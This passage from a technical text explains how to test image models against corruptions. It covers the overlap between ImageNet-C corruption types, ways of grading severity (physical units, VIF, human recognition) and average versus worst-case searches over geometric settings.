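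The three-dimensional versions can also change how methods compare. On ImageNet-C, a network trained with ANT, which adds noise chosen to be difficult, has a lower mean corruption error than one trained with AugMix, which mixes several altered copies of each picture. On the three-dimensional version, the two perform similarly.

### Measuring overlap between families

Two families may look different to a person and still test nearly the same thing. Laugros and colleagues measure this by asking whether a network that has trained on one corruption also becomes better at handling the other. They first define the robustness of a network $m$ to a corruption $c$ as the share of its clean accuracy that survives:

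$$R_c^m=\frac{A_c}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

Comparing corruptions $c_1$ and $c_2$ takes three networks with the same design and training settings. The standard network sees only clean images. Network $m1$ also trains on images altered with $c_1$, and $m2$ on images altered with $c_2$, with half of each training batch altered. The overlap score is

$$O_{c_1,c_2}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m1}-R_{c_2}^{\text{std}}}{R_{c_2}^{m2}-R_{c_2}^{\text{std}}}+\frac{R_{c_1}^{m2}-R_{c_1}^{\text{std}}}{R_{c_1}^{m1}-R_{c_1}^{\text{std}}}\right)\right\}$$

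The first fraction is the gain in robustness to $c_2$ from training on $c_1$, divided by the gain from training on $c_2$ itself. The second fraction swaps $c_1$ and $c_2$. Suppose the standard network's robustness to $c_2$ is 0.40, training on $c_2$ raises it to 0.80, and training on $c_1$ instead raises it to 0.70. The first fraction is then 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. If the second fraction is 0.25, the overlap is 0.5.

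When the two corruptions are identical, both fractions and the score equal 1. When training on either one doesn't help with the other, both fractions are zero or negative, and the maximum sets the score to 0. The score could exceed 1 only if, on average, training on one corruption helped with the other more than training on that other corruption itself did. Averaging also hides whether the benefit is larger in one direction, since fractions of 0.75 and 0.25 give the same score as two fractions of 0.5.

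Laugros and colleagues calculated the overlap score for every pair of ImageNet-C types, using 100 of ImageNet's classes and two network designs, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. The two designs gave very similar results. The types that damage fine texture (noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression) overlapped heavily. The three noises, four blurs and pixelation contributed most to the total overlap. These are 8 of the 15 types, so they have more than half of the weight in the mean corruption error. Laugros and colleagues call a benchmark unbalanced when robustness to the whole benchmark is more closely tied to some of its corruptions than to others.

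They then tested four versions of ResNet-50 that other researchers had trained to be robust. SIN+IN trains on images with altered textures, and DeepAugment trains on images altered by passing them through other networks. All figures below are corruption errors, where AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better.

| Network | Eight overlapping types | Other seven types | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
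| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| SIN+IN | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

The four networks improved by 10 to 22 points on the overlapping types and by 5 to 10 on the rest. The ordinary network started with a higher error on the overlapping types, which left more room for improvement, but the relative improvement was also larger on those types. ANT, for example, cut the error by 26% on the first group and 7% on the second. Laugros and colleagues attribute the pattern to the imbalance of ImageNet-C, which the developers of ANT, AugMix and DeepAugment used to measure their progress. The training methods may also explain part of it, since ANT trains on noise and three of the eight types are noises.

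The imbalance can change which network has the lower average error. Based on the figures in the table, the average over all 15 types is about 64 for ANT and about 66 for AugMix. If the eight overlapping types counted as a single type, the averages would be 67 for ANT and 65 for AugMix.

Border and obstruction test a different property, which Laugros and colleagues call coverage. A benchmark covers a corruption if being robust to the benchmark implies being robust to that corruption. Of the further corruptions they programmed, which included shearing and rain, border and obstruction had zero overlap with all 15 ImageNet-C types. Border replaces a frame 10 to 45 pixels thick around the picture with one random shade. Obstruction does the same to a square 50 to 120 pixels wide at a random position. SIN+IN, ANT and DeepAugment did worse than the ordinary ResNet-50 on both, despite better scores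 on ImageNet-C. AugMix did slightly better than the ResNet-50 on border and matched it on obstruction. The thickest border hides about 64% of an image 224 pixels square, so models may make some errors because the object is no longer visible.

Laugros and colleagues suggest adding a corruption to the test list only if it doesn't overlap with any already on it. This would prevent any group of similar corruptions from dominating the score, but it ignores how often each corruption occurs. A camera used at night, for example, may need several noise tests because its images are often noisy.

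The calculation took 30 training runs, one for each of the 15 corruption types in each of the two network designs, and two weeks on one graphics processor. Each trained network is reused in every comparison that involves its corruption, so 15 runs cover all 105 pairs, and a new candidate needs only one more run per design. Training takes longer with larger networks or all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Agreement between two similar image classifiers does not guarantee the same overlaps in a speech recogniser or a much larger model.

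The score can only compare corruptions that somebody has already programmed. Laugros and colleagues found the gap at border and obstruction because they happened to test those corruptions, and zero overlap with 15 types gives no information about a sixteenth that nobody proposed. Hazard analysis can supply some of the missing candidates. For instance, obstruction follows directly from the guide word "part of", which Zendel and colleagues illustrate with one object partly hidden behind another.

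## Grading severity

After choosing the families, a tester has to choose how strongly to apply each one. Most benchmarks number the strengths. In ImageNet-C, the same number doesn't indicate the same severity across families, so a reader who sees results for blur and fog "at level 3" may wrongly take the two to be equally severe.

### What a level is in ImageNet-C

Each severity level in ImageNet-C is a hand-picked parameter setting. The library yamle includes an adapted copy of the benchmark's code, with a list of five settings for each family. The table gives the settings of four families for images more than 64 pixels wide.

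| Level | Gaussian noise: standard deviation | Defocus blur: radius in pixels | Fog: strength, decay | Fog: contrast left | Contrast reduction: contrast left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 3 | 1.5, 2 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 4 | 2, 2 | 33% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.18 | 6 | 2.5, 1.7 | 29% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.26 | 8 | 2.5, 1.5 | 29% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.38 | 10 | 3, 1.4 | 25% | 5% |

For noise, the setting is the typical size of the random number that the code adds to each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. For defocus blur, it is the radius of the disc that the code spreads each point into. Fog has two settings, strength and decay. The code multiplies a random cloud by the strength, adds it to the photograph, and scales the sum down to fit the range again. If the brightest value in the photograph is 1 and the strength is $s$, the photograph keeps $1/(1+s)$ of its contrast. A lower decay makes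 the cloud more ragged.

Noise of 0.18 and a blur disc with a radius of 6 pixels have no common unit, so you can't tell from the settings which is more severe. Fog and contrast reduction can be compared by how much contrast they leave. At level 1, each leaves 40%, but at level 5 fog leaves 25% and contrast reduction only 5%. Fog also adds a cloud pattern, so it may still be the harder of the two at some levels.

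The steps between levels also differ. Noise grows by roughly half from each level to the next, while brightness rises in equal steps of 0.1. Fog gets no thicker from level 3 to level 4, and only its texture changes. Some scales do not run in one direction. For saturation, one of the four development types, levels 1 and 2 remove colour and levels 3 to 5 add it, so an average over the five levels mixes results on faded and garish pictures. Elastic transformation mostly skews the whole picture at levels 1 and 2, and distorts small areas from level 3 upwards.

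The strength of a perturbation at a given level also depends on image size. At level 3, the strength of Gaussian noise is 0.18 for large images, 0.12 for images 64 pixels wide and 0.08 for images 32 pixels wide. At level 5, it is 0.10 for the smallest images, which is milder than level 2 for the large ones.

### Physical units

One alternative is to grade each family of perturbations in a quantity that has a meaning outside the benchmark. Dodge and Karam (2016) came close to this in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, three years before ImageNet-C and with much finer steps. They tested four networks on altered versions of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten from each class. They raised the standard deviation of the noise from 10 to 100 in steps of 10, and that of the blur from 1 to 9 pixels in steps of 1. They lowered the JPEG quality setting from 20 to 2 in steps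 of 2, and contrast in steps of a tenth.

A fine grid of severity levels shows where each kind of damage starts to lower accuracy. In Dodge and Karam's tests, accuracy under JPEG compression began to fall only below a quality of 10, whereas even moderate blur lowered it significantly. Under noise, the two deeper networks, VGG-16 and GoogleNet, lost accuracy more slowly than the other two. At a noise level of 90, average accuracy fell below 20%. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, as they usually do, this noise level is 0.35 on the scale in the table, slightly below level 5 of ImageNet-C. Dodge and Karam add that people could still easily recognise these images, but they report no experiment to test this.

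Visibility in metres is a natural unit for fog severity. In the optical formula that Kar and colleagues use, an object at distance $d$ keeps a share $e^{-\beta d}$ of its contrast, where $\beta$ is the fog thickness. If visibility means the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, it equals $\ln 20/\beta$, or about $3/\beta$, so $\beta=0.05$ per metre gives a visibility of about 60 metres. A tester could compare severity levels in metres with weather records for the roads where a car will drive. ImageNet-C's fog strength of 2.5 has no equivalent in metres, because its code does not use distance.

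Physical units relate a severity level to the conditions in which the network will be used, but they don't make different types of perturbation comparable, since 60 metres of visibility can't be converted into an amount of noise. They also don't rank images by difficulty, since the same fog hides a distant sign more than a near one. The effect of a setting in pixels depends on the size of the image. A blur disc with a radius of 6 pixels is about 5% as wide as a 224-pixel photograph and about 1% as wide as a 1,000-pixel one.

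### Similarity to the original image

An image-similarity index compares an altered picture with its original and returns one number, which puts different families on the same scale. A simple index is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). For pixel values between 0 and 1 it is

$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the two pictures' pixel values. A higher PSNR means a closer match. Dodge and Karam graded JPEG2000, another compression format, by PSNR from 40 down to 20, and accuracy began to fall below 30.

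PSNR is a poor guide to how recognisable a picture is. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives an MSE of 0.01 and therefore a PSNR of 20 dB. Making every pixel 0.1 brighter gives the same PSNR, but the picture usually looks almost as clear as the original.

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, use an index designed to match human perception more closely. Visual information fidelity (VIF) estimates how much of the visual information in the original survives in the altered copy. From it they define the amount of visible damage to an image $x$ with altered copy $x'$ as

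$$\Delta_v(x,x')=\max\big(0,\,1-\mathrm{VIF}(x,x')\big)$$

so that 0 means no loss and 1 means that nothing is left. The index suits individual images better than a parameter does. The same increase in brightness makes objects in a bright photograph harder to see and objects in a dark one easier to see, although the setting is identical.

To measure robustness, Shen and colleagues draw photographs and parameter settings at random, over the whole range that a corruption function can produce. They calculate $\Delta_v$ for each altered image, group images with the same value $v$, and find the network's accuracy in each group. Then they fit a smooth curve that is not allowed to change direction and take the area under it. The area estimates

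$$\mathcal{R}_a=\mathbb{E}_{v\sim\mathrm{Uniform}(0,1)}\Big[\mathbb{P}\big(f(x')=y\mid\Delta_v(x,x')=v\big)\Big]$$

which is the average accuracy when every amount of visible damage counts equally. If few images fall at some value of $v$, the estimate there becomes less certain but doesn't shift towards the values with more images.

They also checked how much of the scale ImageNet-C covers. They divided the scale into 40 equal parts and counted a part as covered if it contained at least 20 images. ImageNet-C's coverage was low, even though it has 250,000 images for each corruption type, compared with 50,000 in their own test sets.

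The method works only for perturbations that VIF can measure. VIF handles changes to pixel values, but Shen and colleagues say that geometric changes such as rotation would need a different measure. Testers can also change the equal weighting. For a network meant for arctic regions, Shen and colleagues suggest that testers might give more weight to heavy snow.

### Human recognition

Asking people to identify altered images directly measures how hard the images are for people. Shen and colleagues recruited 7,718 participants on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant saw an image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, with a noise pattern between images to limit further processing in the brain. Nobody saw the same photograph twice. Participants gave about 70,000 answers on images altered by 14 kinds of corruption and about 50,000 on originals.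 The researchers mapped the networks' 1,000 classes to the same 16 categories.

A tester can use a curve of human accuracy to limit the strength of each family of perturbations, by choosing an accuracy that people must reach, say 80%, and finding the strength at which they fall below it. Each family's limit then corresponds to the same human accuracy, and the tester can space that family's severity levels between the unaltered picture and the limit.

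Shen and colleagues use the whole curve instead. Let $A^h$ be the area under the human curve and $A^m$ the area under the model's. Let $A^{h>m}$ be the area between the curves where people do better, and $A^{m>h}$ the area between them where the model does better. Their two indices are

$$\mathrm{HMRI}=1-\frac{A^{h>m}}{A^h},\qquad \mathrm{MRSI}=\frac{A^{m>h}}{A^m}$$

The Human-Relative Model Robustness Index (HMRI) is 1 if the model does at least as well as people at every strength. The Model Robustness Superiority Index (MRSI) is 0 if the model never does better than people. Suppose that the area under the human performance curve is 0.60, that people lead by an area of 0.15 on mildly altered images, and that the model leads by 0.05 on badly damaged ones. The area under the model's curve is then 0.50, its HMRI is 0.75 and its MRSI is 0.10. Dividing the model's area by the human area would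 give 0.83, which would not show that the curves cross.

No model in the study fully matched people over the whole range, not even DINOv2-giant, which led the ImageNet-C ranking at the time, though a few did slightly better at particular noise strengths. People coped about equally well with the different types of noise, so one human threshold may serve for several types, which saves money. Networks coped better with some types than others, so they still need a separate test on each.

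Human thresholds depend on the design of the experiment. People would recognise more if they could look for longer, and less if they had to choose among 1,000 classes. The 200-millisecond limit was meant to make the comparison with networks fair, but a radiologist can study a scan for minutes. Human limits may also be the wrong standard for the system, as with the pedestrian hidden by fog.

### The errors of a reference model

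An easier way to measure severity is to use the error of another network. Hendrycks and Dietterich use AlexNet's errors this way in the mean corruption error, but they sum the tested network's errors over the five levels of each type before dividing by AlexNet's sum. This adjusts for the overall difficulty of a type but does not make level 3 of blur comparable with level 3 of fog.

A tester can match the levels themselves by adjusting the settings until the reference network makes the same share of errors on every family at each level, for example 30% at level 1 and 50% at level 2. This method needs no human participants and works for rotation as well as noise. The levels in a later benchmark of corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C are also matched to a reference error.

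The weakness of grading severity with a reference network is that the perturbations that are hardest for it may not be the hardest for other networks. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena and colleagues tested shot noise and solarising, which inverts the colours of all pixels brighter than a threshold. At the highest level, Gemma-3-12B lost 12.9 points of accuracy to shot noise and 10.1 to solarising, while three models from the Qwen3-VL family lost an average of 5.1 and 9.0 points respectively. Switching the reference from Gemma to Qwen would therefore reverse the ranking of the two perturbations.

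### When a higher level is easier

A numbered grid is useful only if higher levels are harder. Saxena and colleagues tested this for the nine models and 42 graded families in their benchmark. Each family has a low, a middle and a high level, ordered by how damaged the pictures look. They counted a violation when a model lost more accuracy at one level than at the next higher one. They also calculated the Spearman rank correlation between level and accuracy loss, which is 1 when the loss rises with each level and −1 when it falls with each level.

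On 869 questions sampled from MMBench, which tests how well models read pictures, 30.2% of the 378 combinations of model and family were violations, and the mean correlation was 0.71. On 532 questions from MMMU-Pro, which covers academic subjects and needs more reasoning, 56.1% were violations and the mean correlation was 0.34. If the three losses came in random order without ties, 83% would be violations and the mean correlation would be 0.

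Saxena and colleagues argue that the violations reflect real model behaviour, because they fixed the random choices in every alteration. But this doesn't remove the chance in sampling the questions. One MMMU-Pro question is worth 0.19 points, and in 188 of the 378 combinations even the high level lowered the score by no more than one point. Two or three questions can reverse the order of such small losses. The models also relied less on the pictures in MMMU-Pro, where removing the picture lowered the score by 11.9 points on average, compared with 46.7 on MMBench. The paper is also inconsistent about whether a tie between two levels counts as a violation, which matters because ties are more likely when losses are small. The 56.1% is therefore weak evidence that the levels are in the wrong order.

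The result for glass blur is much stronger. Averaged over the nine models, it cost 8.1 points on MMBench at the low level, more than most other families cost at the high level. Its effect then shrank as the level rose:

| Models | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL (average of three) | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| InternVL3.5 (average of three) | 9.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10.7 | 8.2 | 5.5 |

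Gemma's loss was about 45 questions larger at the low level than at the high level. Molmo2-8B was an exception, losing 6.3 points at the low level and 6.7 at the middle level. Average losses on MMMU-Pro followed the same reversed order, with a loss of 5.5 points at the low level.

Saxena and colleagues suggest that glass blur is harmful because the models cut a picture into small patches, and scrambled patches no longer match what the models learned. This may explain why glass blur is harmful, but not why stronger glass blur does less harm. ImageNet-C's code blurs the picture, swaps pixels at random with near neighbours, and blurs it again. Its level sets the strength of the blur, the distance of the swaps and the number of rounds of swapping, which goes 2, 1, 3, 2, 2 from level 1 to level 5. For their own levels, Saxena and colleagues list only the strength of the blur, which rises from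 0.5 to 1.3. If the swaps stayed the same, the stronger final blur would smooth away more of the scrambling, which could explain why the harm shrinks. The picture would look blurrier to a person but contain fewer of the jagged edges that may confuse the models. Varying blur strength, swap distance and the number of rounds separately would show whether this is the cause.

Saxena and colleagues also stress that glass blur at the low level hurts more than JPEG compression at the high level, which lowered the scores of the Qwen3-VL models by 0.3 points and those of the InternVL3.5 models by 0.6. This is weaker evidence of a mismatch, because the levels of blur and compression had no common scale. The high level of JPEG compression has a quality of 20, and Dodge and Karam found no significant loss down to that quality in 2016. It is also milder than level 2 of ImageNet-C, which has a quality of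 18. Similarly, the high level of Gaussian noise used by Saxena and colleagues is 0.10, compared with 0.12 at level 2 of ImageNet-C. Differences in image size make these comparisons rough, but part of the models' apparent resistance to noise and compression may come from mild settings.

Some changes, such as turning the picture upside down, have no strength to grade. That change lowered the models' scores by 10.3 points on average, a larger drop than 39 of the 42 graded families caused at their high level. Edits made with image generators can be graded in steps, but the tester has to define the steps.

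### Five levels, a curve or a failure threshold

Even with well-ordered levels, the choice of grid can decide which model looks better. Suppose two models have these error rates, in percent:

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Mean of 1–3 | Mean of 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 10 | 15 | 25 | 60 | 90 | 16.7 | 40 |
| D | 20 | 25 | 30 | 40 | 55 | 25.0 | 34 |

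C does better over levels 1 to 3 combined, and D does better over all five. C would still be slightly ahead if the test stopped at level 4, by 27.5 to 28.8, so D leads overall only because of level 5. If the system will rarely encounter anything worse than level 3, C is the better choice. If people can't make out the level 5 pictures either, D's advantage there may not matter much.

Five fixed levels let every researcher test on the same images and publish a short table, but they don't show where accuracy falls between two levels. C's error rises from 25% to 60% between levels 3 and 4, for example. A straight line between those points suggests a steady rise, but the error could jump suddenly anywhere between them. Shen and colleagues mention ImageNet-CCC, a benchmark with 20 preset values for each parameter, as a step towards a continuous range.

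A curve of error against strength shows where two models cross, which an average does not. With straight lines between the points, C and D cross at about level 3.2, where both have an error of 32%. But the area under the curve depends on the units of the horizontal axis. If the levels are equally spaced, the average error along the curve is 37.5% for C and 33.1% for D. If the levels were ImageNet-C's noise settings and the axis showed the standard deviation of the noise, levels 4 and 5 would be three times as far apart as levels 1 and 2. The averages would then be 47.0% for C and 36.8% for D, so D's lead would more than double even though neither model had changed.

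The smoothing method can also hide a reversal in accuracy. Shen and colleagues use curves that cannot change direction, so a reversal like the one for glass blur would be flattened if it also appeared on their scale of visible damage. Plotting the unsmoothed accuracy beside the curve would show the reversal.

A failure threshold reduces the curve to the perturbation strength at which the error first exceeds a stated limit. With a limit of 50%, D tolerates more damage than C, failing at about level 4.7 rather than about 3.7. With a limit of 20%, C tolerates more, because it reaches the limit at level 2.5 and D is already there at level 1. The ranking therefore depends on how many errors the application can accept. A threshold in physical units is easy to use, since an engineer can turn off a car's automatic driving when visibility falls below the tested value. But a threshold doesn't show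 whether the error beyond it rises slowly or jumps to 90%.

Thresholds are also risky when higher severity levels can be easier than lower ones. If a tester allowed a loss of at most 9 points to glass blur, Gemma-3-12B would pass at the middle and high levels but fail at the low one. A tester who checked only the high level and assumed the model could also handle milder blur would miss the failure.

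## Random settings or the worst setting within a family

Most severity grids vary a family along a single scale from mild to severe, but a family can have several parameters. For example, rotating a picture by up to 30 degrees and shifting it by up to 10% of its size varies the angle, the horizontal shift and the vertical shift. Each combination of these values is a setting. A tester can pick settings at random and count how often the network fails, or search for any setting that makes it fail. The two methods can give very different scores.

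### Two questions about the same family

Let $T_\theta$ be the change with setting $\theta$, $\Theta$ the set of allowed settings, and $P$ the distribution from which the tester draws them. The average accuracy is

$$A_{\text{avg}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\mathbb{P}_{\theta\sim P}\big(f(T_\theta(x))=y\big)\Big]$$

and the worst-case accuracy is the share of inputs that the network gets right at every allowed setting:

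$$A_{\text{worst}}=\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(T_\theta(x))=y\ \text{ for all }\theta\in\Theta\big)$$

The worst case here is taken over a few easily interpreted parameters, whereas the usual adversarial perturbation can change every pixel separately.

Suppose a network misclassifies each image at 1% of the settings. Its average accuracy is then 99%, and its worst-case accuracy is 0%. Another network might misclassify one image in twenty at 20% of the settings and classify the other images correctly at every setting. Its average accuracy is also 99%, but its worst-case accuracy is 95%.

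Testers often approximate the worst case with a worst-of-k score. They try $k$ random settings on each image and count the image as failed if the network gets any of them wrong. If a share $p$ of the settings makes the network fail, the chance of finding a failure is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

For $p=0.01$ this is 9.6% at $k=10$ and 63.4% at $k=100$, and it takes 299 draws to reach 95%. A worst-of-k score therefore has little meaning unless the tester also publishes $k$. The choice of $k$ can even reverse a ranking, as with these two invented networks (accuracy in percent):

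| Network | One draw | Worst of 10 | Worst of 100 | Every setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E: every image fails on 1% of settings | 99.0 | 90.4 | 36.6 | 0 |
| F: a fifth of the images fail on 20% of settings | 96.0 | 82.1 | 80.0 | 80 |

F overtakes E at $k=23$.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) scores CodeGen-16B-mono, a model that writes program code, on the worst of $s$ altered versions. The measured loss grew as $s$ rose from 1 to 10 but began to level off. The paper recommends $s=5$ because the computation required rises in proportion to $s$. A larger $s$ helped more for families with many possible variants, such as changes to the written description of the code's task.

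Worst-of-k accuracy can seem to level off as k grows even when many failures remain. Suppose a network fails on 20% of settings for a fifth of the images and on 0.1% of settings for the rest. Its worst-of-k accuracy would seem to settle near 79% after 20 draws but fall to 29% after 1,000.

The phrase "worst case" can also mean the single setting that does the most damage over the whole test set. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) scores each forecasting model this way, by the fault scenario that degrades it most, and gives the mean over scenarios as a check. A score that picks the worst setting separately for each input is at least as severe. For example, if every image fails on 1% of settings and the failures are spread evenly across settings, accuracy is 99% at every setting but 0% when each image is scored at its own worst setting. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) proposes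 the per-input version for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps. A task counts as a success only if the agent completes it under all $M$ perturbations, so adding a perturbation can lower the score but never raise it.

### Four ways to search

A grid search tries evenly spaced values of every parameter in all combinations. With 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, there are 775 settings per image, or about 39 million runs for the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. A fourth parameter with 31 values would raise this to 24,025 settings per image. A grid can also miss failures that lie between its points.

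Random worst-of-k takes $k$ runs per image, regardless of the number of parameters. It doesn't use the results of earlier draws to choose later ones, so it finds rare failures slowly.

A gradient search starts from one angle and shift and calculates which small change to them would most increase the network's loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from the right answer. It makes that change and repeats. The search needs access to the network's weights, and the perturbation must have a usable derivative.

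Black-box optimisation needs only the network's outputs, and it uses the results so far to choose the next settings. One such method, CMA-ES, draws a batch of settings from a bell-shaped distribution, then moves and reshapes the distribution towards the settings that harmed the network's performance most.

All four methods can find failures but can't rule them out. A search that finds no failure may have missed one, so the accuracy it reports is an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) raises this problem for attacks on individual pixels, where the standard sets of attacks don't show how close they come to the worst case.

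### Rotating and shifting photographs

*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) compared three of these searches on rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to roughly 10% of the image size. The shift limit was 3 pixels for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small photographs in ten classes), and 24 pixels for ImageNet. The grid had the 775 settings described above, with angles 2 degrees apart. The gradient search took 200 steps from a random start. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of networks with standard training.

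| Settings tried on each image | MNIST | CIFAR10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean image) | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| One random setting | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Gradient search, 200 steps | 79.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Worst of 10 random settings | 73.3 | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| Grid of 775 settings | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

On CIFAR10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps lowered accuracy about as much as a single random draw, and on all three datasets ten random draws lowered it more than the gradient steps did. A tester who relied on the gradient search would have estimated worst-case accuracy on CIFAR10 at 63%, when the grid shows it is at most 3%.

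Failures cluster in certain images. If they were spread evenly, with every CIFAR10 image failing on 39% of settings, fewer than 1% of images would survive ten random draws, but 20% did. Engstrom and colleagues counted the harmful settings for each image and found that most images had only a few, while a significant fraction failed on 20% or more of the grid.

To see why the gradient search failed, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss of individual images against angle and shift. The plots had many separate peaks, most of them low, and on MNIST also large flat areas. A gradient search stops at the nearest peak, and on flat areas it has no direction to follow. The network could also misclassify an image at one angle, classify it correctly at a slightly larger one and misclassify it again beyond that. Gradients work much better when an attacker can change every pixel, where earlier research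 had found that the different peaks reach similar heights. A search that can move in thousands of directions has more ways to leave a low peak, and Engstrom and colleagues suspect that the uneven surface is such an obstacle here because there are only three parameters.

Shifting a picture pushes part of it out of the frame, which could have caused some of the drop in accuracy. To check this, Engstrom and colleagues placed the images on a larger black canvas, so that nothing was lost, and trained networks on them. The grid search still lowered accuracy from 73.6% to 15.4% on ImageNet and from 91.8% to 6.6% on CIFAR10. Rotating an image also leaves empty corners, which a photo taken with a tilted camera doesn't have, and the way the tester fills them affects the result. Accuracy dropped significantly when networks trained with black corners were tested with corners that mirrored the picture,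 or the reverse.

A training method can improve average accuracy without improving worst-case accuracy much. When Engstrom and colleagues added random rotations and shifts to the training of the ImageNet network, its accuracy at a random setting rose from 63.4% to 68.6%, but its accuracy at the worst setting on the grid rose only from 31.4% to 32.9%. Its accuracy on clean images fell by ten points. They also trained a network on the worst of ten random settings for each image, which made training about six times slower. That network scored 76.1% on clean images, 73.2% at a random setting and 52.8% at the worst setting on the grid.

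A denser grid would presumably find more failures, but perhaps not many more. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) found that a finer grid of 7,500 settings lowered accuracy only slightly further. It also found that grid search beat gradient methods on rotations and shifts.

### Searching without a grid

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, present GeoRobust, a black-box search that avoids the cost of a full grid. It works on the margin, which is the network's score for the right class minus its highest score for any other class. A negative margin means a wrong answer. The search treats the allowed settings as a box with one side per parameter and proceeds as follows:

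1. It measures the margin at the centre of the box, which is the unaltered picture.
2. It cuts the box into thirds along its longest sides and measures the margin at the centre of each new piece.
3. It selects the pieces that could still contain the lowest margin. These are pieces with a low margin at the centre, and large pieces, where the margin has more room to fall.
4. It cuts the selected pieces and repeats until it runs out of time or the pieces reach a minimum size.

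The method relies on the margin being Lipschitz continuous, meaning that it cannot change faster than some fixed rate as the setting changes. The search can be run without knowing this rate. If $K$ is the rate and $n$ the number of parameters, then after $T$ rounds the lowest margin found is within $K(T+1)^{-1/n}$ of the true lowest. Halving this gap can take about $2^n$ times as many rounds, or eight times as many with three parameters, so the guarantee is of little practical help for families with many parameters.

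Wang, Xu and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels and scale changes of up to 10%. Its clean accuracy was 74%. With all three changes combined, GeoRobust and a grid search both lowered accuracy to 46%, while random search lowered it to 49%. With rotation alone, all three searches lowered it to 58%. Random search fell behind the other two as the number of parameters grew, but only by a few points. GeoRobust took 2.4 seconds per image for one parameter and 4.5 seconds for four.

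They also used it to compare 18 ImageNet classifiers on the combined changes. ResNet101 and Swin had nearly the same clean accuracy, 80.0% and 80.2%, but 54.2% of images survived the search for ResNet101 and 34.6% for Swin. For each image, the tool also estimates how low the margin could fall in the parts it has not searched, and it labels the image verified if the estimate stays above zero. For ResNet-50, 54.0% of images survived the search and 31.1% were verified. For the remaining 23%, the tool found no failure but could not verify the image. Even a verified image could fail, because the estimate uses the steepest slope measured so far and the margin could fall faster between the tested points.

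Black-box search has since also been used to test larger systems than classifiers. In *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, Theau and Ducoffe (2026) applied GeoRobust to a camera-based aircraft landing system. A network finds the four corners of the runway in the image, and a geometric calculation uses them to estimate the aircraft's position. They rotated the image by up to 30 degrees in either direction, varied its contrast, and counted a failure when the estimated position was more than 1,000 metres off.

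On 100 pictures, the gradient search again did no better than random sampling when only the roll varied, and it did worse when contrast varied too. GeoRobust found the most failures at every range of roll. When Theau and Ducoffe allowed 10 degrees of roll and contrast factors from 0.7 to 1.4, the median position error found by the gradient search levelled off at about 500 metres, while the median found by GeoRobust passed 1,000 metres within two seconds per picture. Within 2,600 metres of the runway, GeoRobust needed a roll of around 15 degrees to make the system fail on more than 90% of pictures. From further away it needed about 30 degrees.

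These failures are gross errors, since the median error on unaltered pictures was already about 200 metres. The guarantee behind GeoRobust is also doubtful here. It requires the network to choose the same runway candidate at every setting, which is why Theau and Ducoffe excluded shifts. But they assign an error of 5,000 metres when the network misses the runway altogether, and the guarantee doesn't allow for sudden jumps like that. Their result is good evidence that GeoRobust finds more failures than gradient-based search does, but weaker evidence that it finds the worst one.

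*Eva-VLA* (2025) extends the search to robots, testing four models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The models failed on 4.0% to 23.5% of tasks in unaltered scenes. With object placements found by the search, OpenVLA and UniVLA failed on nearly all of the long tasks. Errors probably add up over a long task, because each movement starts from where the last one ended.

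### Measures between the average and the worst case

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, argue that people usually want something between the two. An average can overlook small regions of settings where the loss is high, and a worst case can depend on a setting that random conditions would practically never produce. Gaussian noise shows the difficulty clearly. It has no upper limit, so its worst case lies arbitrarily far from the original picture. Their measure has a dial $q$:

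$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim P}\big[\ell(f(T_\theta(x)),y)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss. With $q=1$ the formula gives the average loss, and as $q$ grows it approaches the highest loss at any setting. Suppose the loss is 0.1 at 99% of settings and 10 at the remaining 1%. The formula then gives about 0.2 at $q=1$, 6.3 at $q=10$ and 9.5 at $q=100$.

Random sampling estimates the measure badly when $q$ is large, because a few rare settings then account for most of its value. Rice and colleagues start by sampling at random and gradually favour settings with a higher loss. They tested a network with standard training on CIFAR10, drawing 500 settings per image from combinations of mirroring, rotations of up to 10 degrees, changes of scale and small crops. At $q=1000$, random sampling gave an estimate of 3.9 and their method gave 4.9. The highest loss they found averaged 5.6.

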